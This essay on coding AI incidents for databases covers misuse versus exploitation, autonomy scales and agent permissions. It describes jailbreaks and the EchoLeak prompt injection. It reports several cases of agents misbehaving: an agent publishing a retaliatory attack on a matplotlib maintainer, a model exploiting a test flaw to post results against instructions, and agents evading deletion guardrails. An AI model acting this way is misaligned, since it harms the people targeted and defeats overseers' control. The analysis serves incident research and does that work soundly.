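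The AI Incident Database's *Incident 259* shows why the base model needs its own field. The description attributes GPT-J to OpenAI, but the model's documentation, *GPT-J 6B*, shows that EleutherAI published it. The editors entered only Kilcher as developer, so the mistake does not affect the database's developer field. A language model that extracts company names from the description could still add the incident to OpenAI's total. The OECD's entry, *AI Bot Trained on 4chan Floods Forum with Hate Speech* (2022), avoids this mistake but is less informative, because it names Kilcher and no base model developer.

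Hugging Face belongs in the host field but not among the causes of the posts, because Kilcher released the model publicly only after his bots had made them. If someone who downloaded the model later used it for harassment, that would be a separate incident, and hosting could be a contributing factor.

### Is the original developer a cause?

EleutherAI had warned that GPT-J could produce offensive text and was not meant for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Kilcher argued that people could do the same harm with GPT-2, an older model. If he was right, the posts would probably have appeared without GPT-J, so EleutherAI should not be coded as a cause. The Gradient objects that GPT-4chan was already tuned to produce hate speech and therefore saved others work, but that objection applies to Kilcher's modification and release, not to EleutherAI.

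OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) is harder to code. It names Meta's Llama and Google DeepMind's Gemma among thousands of models that criminals were exploiting for scams, phishing and child sexual abuse material. The summary attributes this to removed safety features and poor platform security.

There are good reasons to name Meta and Google in such a record. They created the abilities that the criminals used, and they chose to release the models in a way they could not reverse. A developer can foresee that refusals offer little protection when a free program can remove them in minutes. The people who modify models are often anonymous, so the base model may be the only thing that connects fifty derivatives. Researchers need to be able to find those derivatives to study whether some models resist tampering better than others.

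There are also strong reasons not to treat them as a cause. The developer can't see who is running a derivative or switch it off, and a criminal who could not get Llama might well have used another model. Popular base models would also get the most entries because more people modify them, so the market-share problem would return in a different form.

The lineage fields should include the base model's developer whenever it is known, but the list of causes should include the developer only if there is evidence about the particular incident. The best evidence comes from giving the same request to the original model and the derivative. If both comply, the original model's training is a contributing factor that the developer could have changed. If only the derivative complies, the modification is the cause that the coder can confirm.

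This test does not settle whether the original model's training contributed to the harm. An original model that refuses to write malware may still have learned how from its training material, and its developer could perhaps have left that material out. The right value for this factor is "possible" unless someone shows that a model trained without the material could not have done the harm. Whether the developer was wrong to release the weights is a question of blame and belongs in the field for formal findings.

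Counts by developer should separate incidents involving a released model from those involving its derivatives. If 40 of 100 derivative incidents involve models derived from Llama, Llama may be easy to misuse, or 40 percent of all derivatives may descend from it. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many people run each family of derivatives, and nobody has those figures for models on private computers.

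## Misuse, malfunction and adversarial exploitation

A criminal who runs scams on an altered Llama model and a pharmacy whose assistant gives the wrong dose can both appear in AIID as the deployer of a harmful system, although only the criminal intended the harm. Three labels cover most differences of this kind. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a system to do harm. In malfunction, a system does harm that neither its user nor its deployer intended, and no attacker is involved. In adversarial exploitation, an attacker manipulates a system against its user, deployer or developer.

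### Four questions

A coder can choose among the labels by answering four questions in order:

1. Who wanted the harmful result: the user, the deployer, the developer, a third party or nobody? Choosing to use AI doesn't count. The person must have sought the harm or known that it was part of the plan.
2. Did the system do what its user asked?
3. Did anyone get past a safeguard, such as a trained refusal, a filter or a rule in the system prompt?
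4. Did a third party plant instructions in material that the system read?

The table applies them to six invented events at the pharmacy.

| Event | Who wanted harm | Did as the user asked | Safeguard bypassed | Planted instructions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells a customer to double her dose | Nobody | No | No | No | Malfunction |
| A customer asks for a forged prescription and gets one | User | Yes | No | No | Misuse |
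| The assistant refuses, and the customer tricks it into writing the forgery | User | Yes | Yes | No | Misuse, with a safeguard failure |
| A stranger hides text in a leaflet that makes the assistant recommend double doses | Third party | No | If there was one | Yes | Adversarial exploitation |
| A customer tricks the assistant into giving him free medicine | User | Yes | Yes | No | Adversarial exploitation of the pharmacy |
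| A customer gets his forgery, and the assistant adds another patient's address by mistake | User (forgery); nobody (leak) | Partly | No | No | Misuse and malfunction |

"Malfunction" is an awkward word for some of the events it covers. For example, a user may tell an agent to delete a folder without realizing that it holds her only copy of her tax records. Nobody wanted the loss, but the software worked correctly. The answer to question 2 distinguishes this case from one in which the agent exceeded its instructions.

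Question 1 is the hardest because coders can't observe intent. They can look for conduct that would make little sense without it, such as disguising the purpose of a request, impersonating someone or collecting the money. If the sources describe no such conduct, answering "unknown" is better than guessing intent from how bad the outcome was.

### Coding jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a deliberate attempt by the user to manipulate the model, whereas a prompt injection is manipulative text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Coders should therefore record who wrote the manipulative text. News stories often leave this unclear because journalists use both terms for any manipulation of a chatbot.

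When an incident involves a jailbreak, the more useful rule is to code it as adversarial exploitation if the manipulated system harms its own user, deployer or developer, and as misuse if a user uses it to harm anyone else. The forged prescription and the free medicine therefore get different labels in the table, although the customer may have used the same trick. Read literally, the definition of adversarial exploitation would cover every jailbreak, because the user manipulates the model against the wishes of the developer who trained it to refuse. Much of the most serious misuse would then no longer be coded as misuse.

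Not every prompt injection defeats a safeguard. If the software firm never built a check on uploaded leaflets, the right value is "none in place", and the remedy is to build that check.

### The MIT causal taxonomy

MIT's researchers developed their classification of causes to sort risks described in published documents. It has three variables. AI Incident Database's *MIT* gives the definitions and the counts for 988 incidents:

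| Variable | What it records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether a human, an AI or something else is presented as the main cause | AI 699; human 281; other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560; intentional 416; other 12 |
| Timing | Whether the risk arose before or after deployment | After 958; before 22; other 8 |

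A jailbreak is a good test of the coding scheme because a person intends the harm and a safeguard also fails. Suppose a fraudster tricks a chatbot into writing messages that its developer trained it to refuse. A coder could record the entity as "Human", because that definition includes improper use, or as "AI", because that definition includes generating harmful content. Intent is also ambiguous, since the fraudster wanted an outcome that the developer had tried to prevent. Timing is debatable too, because the fraud happened after deployment but the weakness probably dates from training, and the definition of a pre-deployment risk includes vulnerabilities in the model.

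Most coders would probably choose human, intentional and post-deployment. Those values describe the fraudster correctly but omit the failed safeguard. Incidents in which a fraudster used a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards, or an attacker planted instructions in someone else's email, would receive the same three values. The taxonomy therefore can't distinguish between plain misuse, a jailbreak and a prompt injection, which call for quite different remedies.

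With MIT's separate list of risk domains, a coder could better distinguish a hacker who uses a model from a hacker who attacks one, at least when the harm involves computer security. The list has one subdomain for cyberattacks carried out with AI and another for security vulnerabilities in AI systems and attacks on them.

### What "intentional" covers

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the tracker labels about half of all reported incidents as intentionally caused. The share on AIID's page is 42 percent (416 of 988), presumably because that page shows an older snapshot. Both figures come from language models, whose labels do not always match the consensus of human experts.

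AIID's page lists only 283 incidents in the domain for malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents lie outside it. The count of intentional incidents therefore doesn't show that half of AI incidents are attacks. An incident is coded as intentional if the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal, but the goal need not be malicious and the variable doesn't record whose goal it was. A voice-cloning scam qualifies, and so might a company's knowing use of a biased hiring system because it is cheap.

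At least 127 of the 416 intentional incidents have an AI in the entity field as the main cause, since only 289 incidents in total have a human or "other" cause. A few of these could be systems that pursued a harmful goal, but in many cases a person probably wanted the harm and the language model coded the AI as the cause because the AI had produced the content.

The share of incidents classed as deliberate also depends on the kinds of incident that people report. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems in its tracker, and impersonation is rarely accidental. Under the older AIID scheme that recorded intent, coders marked only 4 of 100 incidents as deliberate or expected. The methods and samples differ too much to establish a trend, but the growth of deepfakes probably explains much of the gap.

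### 499 generative AI incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* addresses the same problem with a longer list of causes, which human coders applied to each incident. Its researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the AIID and AIAAIC databases, removed duplicates and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader.

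Li and Bickersteth's *Existing Risks of Generative AI* codes each incident as a chain in which a sociotechnical failure, meaning a problem with the technology, its makers, its users or the institutions around it, leads to a harm that affects a stakeholder. One example is the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The failures are hallucination and improper use, the harms are to reputation and civil rights, and the stakeholders are Crabill and his client. Under the four questions, this is a malfunction, and the "improper use" code adds that a professional should have checked the output.

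Two researchers drew up preliminary codebooks from earlier taxonomies, trained together on a random 10 percent of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to resolve every disagreement. They could assign each incident up to two harms, two stakeholders and as many failures as applied. They give no kappa in their methods, so readers can't tell how often the two disagreed before reaching consensus.

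| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); ignoring contextual norms (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19); failed guardrails (13) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with data collection (86); poor training data (25) |
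| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Malicious use accounts for 40 percent of the incidents. The share of deliberate conduct could rise to 56 percent if it also includes undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students passing off a chatbot's work as their own. A headline about "intentional" incidents could use either figure, depending on whether the writer means intent to harm or intent to use AI where others would object.

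The most common harms were to autonomy (178 incidents), mainly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. Only nine incidents involved physical harm. Malicious use was the most common failure for images, audio and video, and hallucination was a common one for text.

Surprisingly few incidents are labeled as safeguard failures. Weakness against adversarial prompts and failed guardrails together have 32 labels, so at most 6 percent of the incidents have either one. Coders could list every failure that applied, but they assigned only 557 labels to 499 incidents, about 1.1 each. This is most likely because reporters describe the fake video and the victim but don't know whether the tool refused at first. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that no safeguard failed.

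When the sources did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst plausible case. For example, after a chatbot persuaded a woman to euthanize her dog, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This rule makes coding more consistent, but it mixes confirmed harm with possible harm. The conference version is more careful about causes than the preprint. The preprint's abstract describes use-related issues as causing most incidents, while the conference version describes failures as "associated with" them and calls the analysis "strictly correlative".

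### Earlier taxonomies

The Carnegie Mellon researchers built on work that paid less attention to misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* recounts that Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 incidents for a 2022 taxonomy of engineering failures. The Carnegie Mellon researchers started with that taxonomy but had to add failures of use, because so many of their incidents had no engineering fault. Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy, TASRA, used a decision tree, but to classify risks to society as a whole rather than single incidents.

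Two studies from 2024 reached opposite results about who gets hurt. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and found that most of the harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Hutiri and colleagues examined 35 incidents with speech generators and found that most of the harm fell on other people. The Carnegie Mellon results resemble those for speech generators. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest that generative AI causes different harms from older systems. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in who coded the incidents and how.

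### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into about thirty organizations. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers succeeded in a few cases.

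The answers to the four questions are fairly clear, and they make this incident misuse with a safeguard failure. The attackers, who were the users, wanted the harm and chose the targets. Claude mostly did what they asked and carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work, while humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by misleading it about the purpose of the work, and no third party planted instructions.

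Coders would disagree on MIT's entity variable here, because an AI did most of the work but people supplied the goal. How much of the work the AI did is a matter of autonomy, and it shouldn't affect how coders record who wanted the result.

Claude also sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. These were malfunctions from the attackers' point of view, and Anthropic describes them as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They did not cause the harm, so they belong in the incident's description rather than among its causes.

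The two main databases handled the case differently. The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page, named after Anthropic's designation for the group, lists the attackers as the deployer and Anthropic as the developer. It also lists the same attackers under two other names, "Unknown Chinese state-sponsored entity" and a description of a state-linked operator, so a simple count would give three deployers. The jailbreak is mentioned only in the incident description, so researchers would have to search the text to find it.

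OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classifies the event as an incident caused by misuse. The monitor's language model also wrote a reason for each article, and these reasons vary. One cites "misuse and malfunction (hallucinations)" as having enabled the attacks, whereas Anthropic said the errors hindered them. Another refers to "malfunction or misuse". The entry lists the system's task as "content generation", which poorly describes an agent that searched networks and extracted data.

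Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and the OECD notes in its entry that some experts were skeptical. The coder should mark the attackers' identity as Anthropic's assessment and grade the evidence for that assessment separately from the evidence that Claude was involved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven harm areas that include influence operations, surveillance and fraud. WDBO quotes the report's warning that these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Coders shouldn't add those accounts to a count of incidents, because one campaign can use many accounts and many of the banned users may have harmed nobody.

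### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an email with instructions that could make Copilot disclose private information to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to do anything, and that Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

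Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes an assessment for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated three days after publication, that lists "Exploitation: none". This doesn't rule out that someone used the flaw, but no victim has been reported. A coder who read only the headline might still record a theft.

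The discovery is best coded as a demonstrated exploitation, with researchers as the attacker and no realized harm. The answers to the four questions conflict because the researchers planted instructions and got past Copilot's protections, as in adversarial exploitation, but nobody involved wanted harm, which would suggest a malfunction. Under the OECD's definitions it would be a hazard, and in AIID an issue at most. If a criminal had sent the same email and received a company's files, the mechanism would be the same, but the intent and harm would be different.

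EchoLeak also shows why the safeguard and the attacker need separate entries. Ezell and colleagues point out that a single injection can have both a system factor, such as poor input filtering, and a contextual factor, the malicious text. Microsoft could fix the filtering but had no control over what outsiders emailed to its users.

### Three fields instead of one category

A database that allows only one of the three labels per incident loses information whenever two apply. Suppose coders have 100 incidents, 40 of which are misuse, and ten of those 40 involved a jailbreak. If they code all 40 as misuse, the ten failed safeguards disappear from the statistics. If they code the ten as exploitation, misuse appears to be a quarter less common than it was. Separate fields avoid the choice:

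| Field | Values | Espionage campaign | EchoLeak | Pharmacy dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: who wanted the harm | User; deployer; developer; third party; nobody; unknown; not assessed | User | Nobody | Nobody |
| Safeguard | None in place; held; failed without an attack; bypassed by jailbreak; bypassed by injection; unknown; not assessed | Bypassed by jailbreak | Bypassed by injection | Unknown |
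| Attacker: who manipulated the system | None; user; third party; researcher; unknown; not assessed | User | Researcher | None |

The intent and attacker fields can have different values. A scammer who uses a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards intends harm but doesn't manipulate the system, while a security researcher manipulates a system without intending harm. Software can derive a single label for a simple chart from these fields and the list of harmed parties, but it can't recover the fields from that label. Where two parties intended different harms, or an incident combines misuse with a malfunction, the coder should fill in the fields once for each harm.

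Using three fields instead of one adds work and gives coders more chances to disagree. If each judgment takes two minutes, coding 1,600 incidents takes about 53 hours with one field and 160 with three, and a second coder doubles both figures. The real increase would probably be smaller, since reading the reports takes most of the time and coders do that anyway.

If two coders matched on each of the three fields 85 percent of the time and their disagreements were independent, they would match on all three for only 61 percent of incidents (0.85³). Disagreements probably cluster in the badly documented cases, which would raise that figure somewhat. The safeguard field is likely to be the weakest, with many entries marked "unknown", because sources so rarely mention safeguards. A project with little money could mark that field "not assessed" unless a source mentions a refusal, a filter or a trick,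 and have its second coder concentrate on intent.

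## How autonomous the system was

Autonomy is how far a system acted without human direction or approval. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work in the espionage campaign is one measure of it. AIID's basic fields do not record autonomy. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to describe the authority an agent used, such as deleting files or sending messages, and not to treat a marketing label like "agentic" as evidence. CSET's harm scheme has a field for autonomy, with three levels.

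### CSET's three levels

The definitions below condense those in AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*.

| Level | Short name | How the system operates |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy1 | Fully autonomous | Independently, with no simultaneous human oversight, interaction or intervention |
| Autonomy2 | Human on the loop | Independently, but a human can observe and override its decisions in real time |
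| Autonomy3 | Human in the loop | It gives information to a human, who actively chooses to proceed |

CSET numbers its autonomy levels in the opposite order from most other scales, with Autonomy1 as the most autonomous. Anyone merging CSET's data with another collection has to reverse the numbers.

The levels work well for a system that makes one kind of decision. A taxi that drives itself with nobody watching is Autonomy1, a test car with a safety driver is Autonomy2, and a program that recommends a bail decision to a judge is Autonomy3. Agents are harder to code because one agent can act at several levels. Suppose a pharmacy's stock-ordering agent emails suppliers without asking, but the manager has to approve every order. The emails are Autonomy1 and the orders are Autonomy3. If an email discloses a patient's name, a coder who looks at the harmful step would choose Autonomy1, while one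 who looks at the whole product might choose Autonomy3, because a human makes the important decisions.

The coder should rate the system's autonomy at the step that led to the harm, rather than average it over all the steps. An agent that takes 200 steps and asks for approval at ten acts alone at the other 95 percent, but the harm could still come from one of the ten.

CSET's definitions also don't specify which human they mean. The pharmacy's customer actively chose to follow the assistant's advice, which suggests Autonomy3, but nobody at the pharmacy saw the advice before she did, which suggests Autonomy1. Autonomy2 is also worded inconsistently. The definition above requires only that a human can observe the system, but the charts page on the AI Incident Database describes a human who "actively observes" it. A manager who could have watched the agent but was at lunch meets only the first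 wording. The same page describes the field as autonomy "at the time of the incident" but then defines autonomy as a capability.

### Scales built around the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement and names each level after the user's role.

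| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps when asked, or suggests help | Plan and decide everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the agent's work or take over |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback, pause it, request changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approve, reject, supply a password |
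| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The pharmacy's stock agent fits L4 fairly well, so this scale handles partial approval better than CSET's. The scale's main limitation for incident coding is that it rates an agent's design, so an agent built to consult its owner is still L3 even if the owner ignores it. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so an L1 agent could take instructions from software with no person present. A coder should therefore record whether the user was human.

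The names of the levels can mislead too. In an earlier scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, Morris and colleagues named the levels after the AI's role. Their "consultant" is an AI that takes on a substantive role only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, and the agent is in charge of the work.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring a product's autonomy level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator runs the agent on test tasks with no help, then adds user involvement one step at a time until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The amount of involvement needed determines the agent's autonomy level. This method partly undermines their separation of autonomy from capability, because a better model would pass with less help and get a higher level even if its builder hadn't changed when it consults the user.

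Inspectors can also assess autonomy by checking an agent's code for approval steps and limits. Feng and colleagues consider this inexpensive and low-risk, but note that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact. Usage records can capture that interaction, including each approval, each interruption and the time between human messages, but they are hard to obtain.

| Approach | What it relies on | Who can observe it | What a news report usually reveals |
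|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's levels | Whether a person oversaw the system | Deployer and user | Whether someone was present, if the reporter asked |
| Feng and colleagues' roles | When the product involves its user | Builder; anyone who tries the product | The product's name |
| Assisted evaluation | The least help the agent needs on test tasks | Evaluators with access to the agent | Nothing |
| Code inspection | Approval steps, limits and default instructions | Builder; anyone, if the code is public | Nothing beyond a link to public code |
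| Usage records | Approvals, interruptions, gaps between human messages | User and provider | Excerpts that one of them chose to publish |

### Four fields instead of one level

A single autonomy level combines four facts that can differ within the same incident. Suppose a coding agent has a setting that turns approvals off, but its user leaves them on. The agent asks before deleting a folder, and the user clicks "yes" within a second without reading the request. The product allowed a great deal of autonomy, the user granted little, the agent exercised little, and no human checked the decision. Under CSET's field, this incident would still be Autonomy3, the least autonomous level.

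| Field | Permitted values | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy the product allows | Approval always required; approval required for some actions; approval optional; no approval step available | Documentation or code for the version in use |
| Autonomy the user granted | Approve every action; approve some actions; approval not required; told not to ask | Settings and standing instructions |
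| Autonomy exercised in the harmful step | A human carried it out; a human approved it; the agent followed a specific instruction; the agent chose it under a general instruction; the agent acted against an instruction | Full log of the session |
| Human attention paid | Reviewed the step beforehand; approved without evident review; watched without intervening; learned of it afterwards | Timestamps, messages, the person's own account |

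Each field also needs "unknown" and "not assessed" as options. "User" means the person who gave the agent its task. If someone else deployed the agent, the coder should note whose settings applied.

Attention should have its own field because approvals lose their value when people stop reading the requests. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for L4 agents. They add that an L4 agent that can make money after one simple approval may be about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none. Attention is also the hardest field to fill in. A log can show that someone approved a command in one second, but if they took a minute, it rarely shows whether they were reading the command.

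Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would be useful for the product field. A third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given set of tools in a given environment, and changing the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate. Until something like them exists, the coder has to look up the documentation.

A project that can record only one field should choose the autonomy exercised in the harmful step, because it is closest to what happened and news reports are most likely to describe it. If the project also records the attention field, software can derive a rough CSET level for comparison with older incidents: Autonomy3 if a human approved the step, Autonomy2 if a human was watching, and Autonomy1 if neither was true.

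### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping".

On the first day, outsiders could judge the agent only by its public behavior. Willison (2026) thought it "autonomous enough" to have answered the rejection with a link to its own post. Shambaugh then collected the agent's GitHub activity and described it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had been active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that nobody was approving each action, but the owner could still have sent a single message telling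 the agent to retaliate.

The owner came forward anonymously several days later and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. In the statement, quoted in a later post on The Shamblog, the owner said they supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

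Coders, especially automated ones, could easily misread the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" in the statement. The surrounding denials make it fairly clear that the word "not" is missing.

With the evidence grades from A (confirmed) to E (claim only), the four fields look like this:

| Field | Value | Basis and grade |
|---|---|---|
| Product allows | Approval optional | Continuous GitHub activity (B) |
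| User granted | Told not to ask | Owner's statement (E) |
| Exercised | The agent chose the step under a general instruction | Owner's statement (E); GitHub confirms only the activity |
| Attention paid | Learned of it afterwards | Owner's statement (E) |

Three of the four values therefore depend on an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their involvement. Shambaugh found some support for the statement in the agent's personality file, because the copy the owner shared matched one the agent had posted. This support is weak because the owner could also upload posts to the agent's blog. Usage records would be much better evidence, but the owner switched among models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

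Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave this case their highest score for scheming and write that the agent acted outside its system prompt and its deployer's intentions. But those intentions are known only from the owner's statement, and the personality file contained instructions not to stand down ("Don't stand down") and to push back when necessary. "Acted against an instruction" would therefore be too strong a value for the exercised field.

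Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations. The table splits the explanation in which the owner was involved into two, because CSET's scale has different codes for an order and an approval.

| What happened | Shambaugh's odds | CSET | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without instruction or review | 75% | Autonomy1 | L4 |
| The owner ordered the attack and left the agent to it | 20%, together with the next row | Autonomy1 | L4 |
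| The owner read the post and approved it | See above | Autonomy3 | L4 |
| A human posed as an agent, perhaps using a chatbot | 5% | Autonomy3 if a chatbot was used | L1 if a chatbot was used |

If the most likely explanation is right, the case gets CSET's most autonomous level but only the second-highest of Feng and colleagues' levels. Their highest level, L5, requires that the user have no way to influence the agent except an off-switch, and this owner could send it messages. A coder who judged by what the owner did, rather than could have done, would choose L5. CSET's scale is ambiguous in the same way, because the owner could arguably have observed and overridden the agent, which would make the case Autonomy2.

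The scales differ most if the owner approved the post. That approval would move the case from CSET's most autonomous level to its least autonomous, but on the other scale it would stay at L4, where the user's normal role is to approve things.

Both scales measure human involvement while the agent works, so an agent that is given a malicious task and left alone counts as highly autonomous. The scales therefore don't show whether the owner ordered the attack, which was the question people argued about most. The "exercised" field and the field for who wanted the harm do show this.

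The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* records the case without any CSET coding. It lists two deployers, the agent MJ Rathbun and its unknown owner. Listing the agent conveys that it acted with some independence, but it also adds software to any count of the people and organizations that deploy AI. An autonomy field would record the independence without affecting that count.

### Whether coders would agree

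Nobody appears to have published a figure for how well coders agree on autonomy in agent incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement only on their scheming scores, which combine several judgments.

CSET could probably supply a figure for agreement between its annotators on its own field. The AI Incident Database has separate taxonomies for individual annotators, so their original answers may still exist. But few of the nearly 300 incidents CSET coded are likely to involve agents, so high agreement would not show that the levels work for a case like MJ Rathbun's.

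A new study would need about 200 agent incidents, with roughly equal numbers documented by logs, by a company or owner's account, and by news reports alone. Two coders would read the same sources and independently assign a CSET level, a level on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the four separate values. They would mark the passage they relied on for each answer, so that the researchers could tell whether the coders disagreed about the facts or the definitions.

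The number of incidents matters because kappa is imprecise in small samples. A rough 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement, c the agreement expected by chance and n the number of incidents. If coders agree on 80 percent of incidents and chance would give 40 percent, kappa is 0.67. With 50 incidents, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.48 and 0.85, a range too wide to be of much use. With 200 incidents, the range narrows to 0.57–0.76. The researchers should use weighted kappa for the two ordered scales and report separately how often only one coder chose "unknown".

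Two variations would show where disagreement comes from. For half the incidents, the researchers could tell both coders which step to rate. If the coders agree much more on that half, the instructions need a rule for choosing the step more than they need new levels. The coders could also rate the well-documented incidents twice, first from the early news stories alone and then with the logs or statements added. The share of ratings that change would indicate how far to trust an autonomy value based only on news reports.

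## Agent actions, permissions and reversibility

An autonomy value shows whether a person approved the harmful step, but not what the agent changed, whether it had permission, or whether anyone could repair the damage. Those facts need separate fields, with one entry per action, because an agent can take several actions in one session that differ in all these respects.

### Turning a mishap into a list of actions

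Suppose the pharmacy's manager tells the stock-ordering agent to tidy the supplier list but keep every supplier the pharmacy has used this year. The agent deletes 40 suppliers, six of which the pharmacy still uses, and then emails all 40 to say it has closed their accounts. The coder should enter the deletion and the emails as two actions, although a newspaper would probably treat them as one blunder.

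| Field | What the coder enters | Deletion | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used | The function through which the agent acted | Supplier database | Email account |
| Object affected | What it changed, copied or sent, and whose it was | 40 of the pharmacy's records | 40 suppliers' inboxes |
| Permission held | The access it had at that moment, and who gave it | Edit and delete, from the manager | Send, from the manager |
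| Instruction in force | The wording that covered this step | Keep this year's suppliers | None |
| Permission exceeded | The type of breach, if any | Against instructions | None |
| Effect | What changed as a result | Six active suppliers missing | 40 firms misinformed |
| Detection | Who noticed, and when | Manager, next morning | A supplier, within an hour |
| Recovery | What anyone did about it, and the result | Restored from a backup | Corrections sent |

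A new entry starts whenever the tool, the object or the permission changes, so 40 delete commands on the same list count as one action. A statement the agent makes to its user also counts as an action if the user relies on it, because a false report can delay the repair.

The permission field should cover every action the agent could have taken, even those it didn't take. The coder can then compare the permissions with the task to identify excessive access, which Ezell and colleagues count among the causes of incidents. For example, an agent that tidies a list may need permission to hide entries, but it probably doesn't need permission to delete them permanently.

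### Three types of breach

An agent can exceed its permission in three ways:

- It acts within its access but against instructions, as the stock agent did when it deleted active suppliers.
- It uses access that someone gave it by mistake. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes tests in which the prompt told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open.
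- It obtains access that nobody gave it, for example by exploiting a software flaw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues observed a modest version of this in coding agents that got around guardrails meant to stop them from deleting files.

To classify the access, the coder can ask whether anyone entitled to grant it did so and, if so, whether they meant to. Whether the action broke an instruction is a separate question, so one action can involve two breaches. IST mentions an OpenAI model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent about an hour finding a flaw in its test environment so that it could submit them publicly on GitHub. The model used access it was never granted and also violated its instructions.

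Passwords left in public are a borderline case. Their owner made a mistake but didn't give them to the agent, so "never granted" is the right value. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. If an agent ignored instructions, it needs a technical block or better training. If it was given access by mistake, the settings need to be checked. If it obtained access that nobody gave it, the security flaw needs to be repaired.

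### A scale for reversibility

Reversibility has four parts, and the coder should record them separately:

| Part | Values |
|---|---|
| Extent: can anyone undo the effect? | 0: nothing to undo; 1: fully; 2: partly; 3: not at all |
| By whom | User; deployer; provider; an outsider who must cooperate; nobody |
| How quickly | Hours from discovery to repair, measured or estimated |
| With what loss | What stays missing afterwards, such as recent work, money or secrecy |

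Each part also needs the options "unknown" and "not assessed". A single combined score would hide important differences, such as recovery time. A user who restores a file in five minutes and a provider who takes three weeks to restore a customer database can both achieve a full repair, but three weeks without that database could ruin a small company.

Possible and actual recovery also need separate entries. If a working backup exists but nobody tries it, the extent is 1 and the recovery field is "none".

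Restoring a backup usually loses any changes made since the backup. If the software makes a copy every T hours and data is deleted at a random moment, the average loss is T/2 hours of changes, or 12 hours for a nightly backup. Slow detection makes this worse. A company that keeps seven nightly copies and notices corrupted records on the tenth day will find the corruption in every copy.

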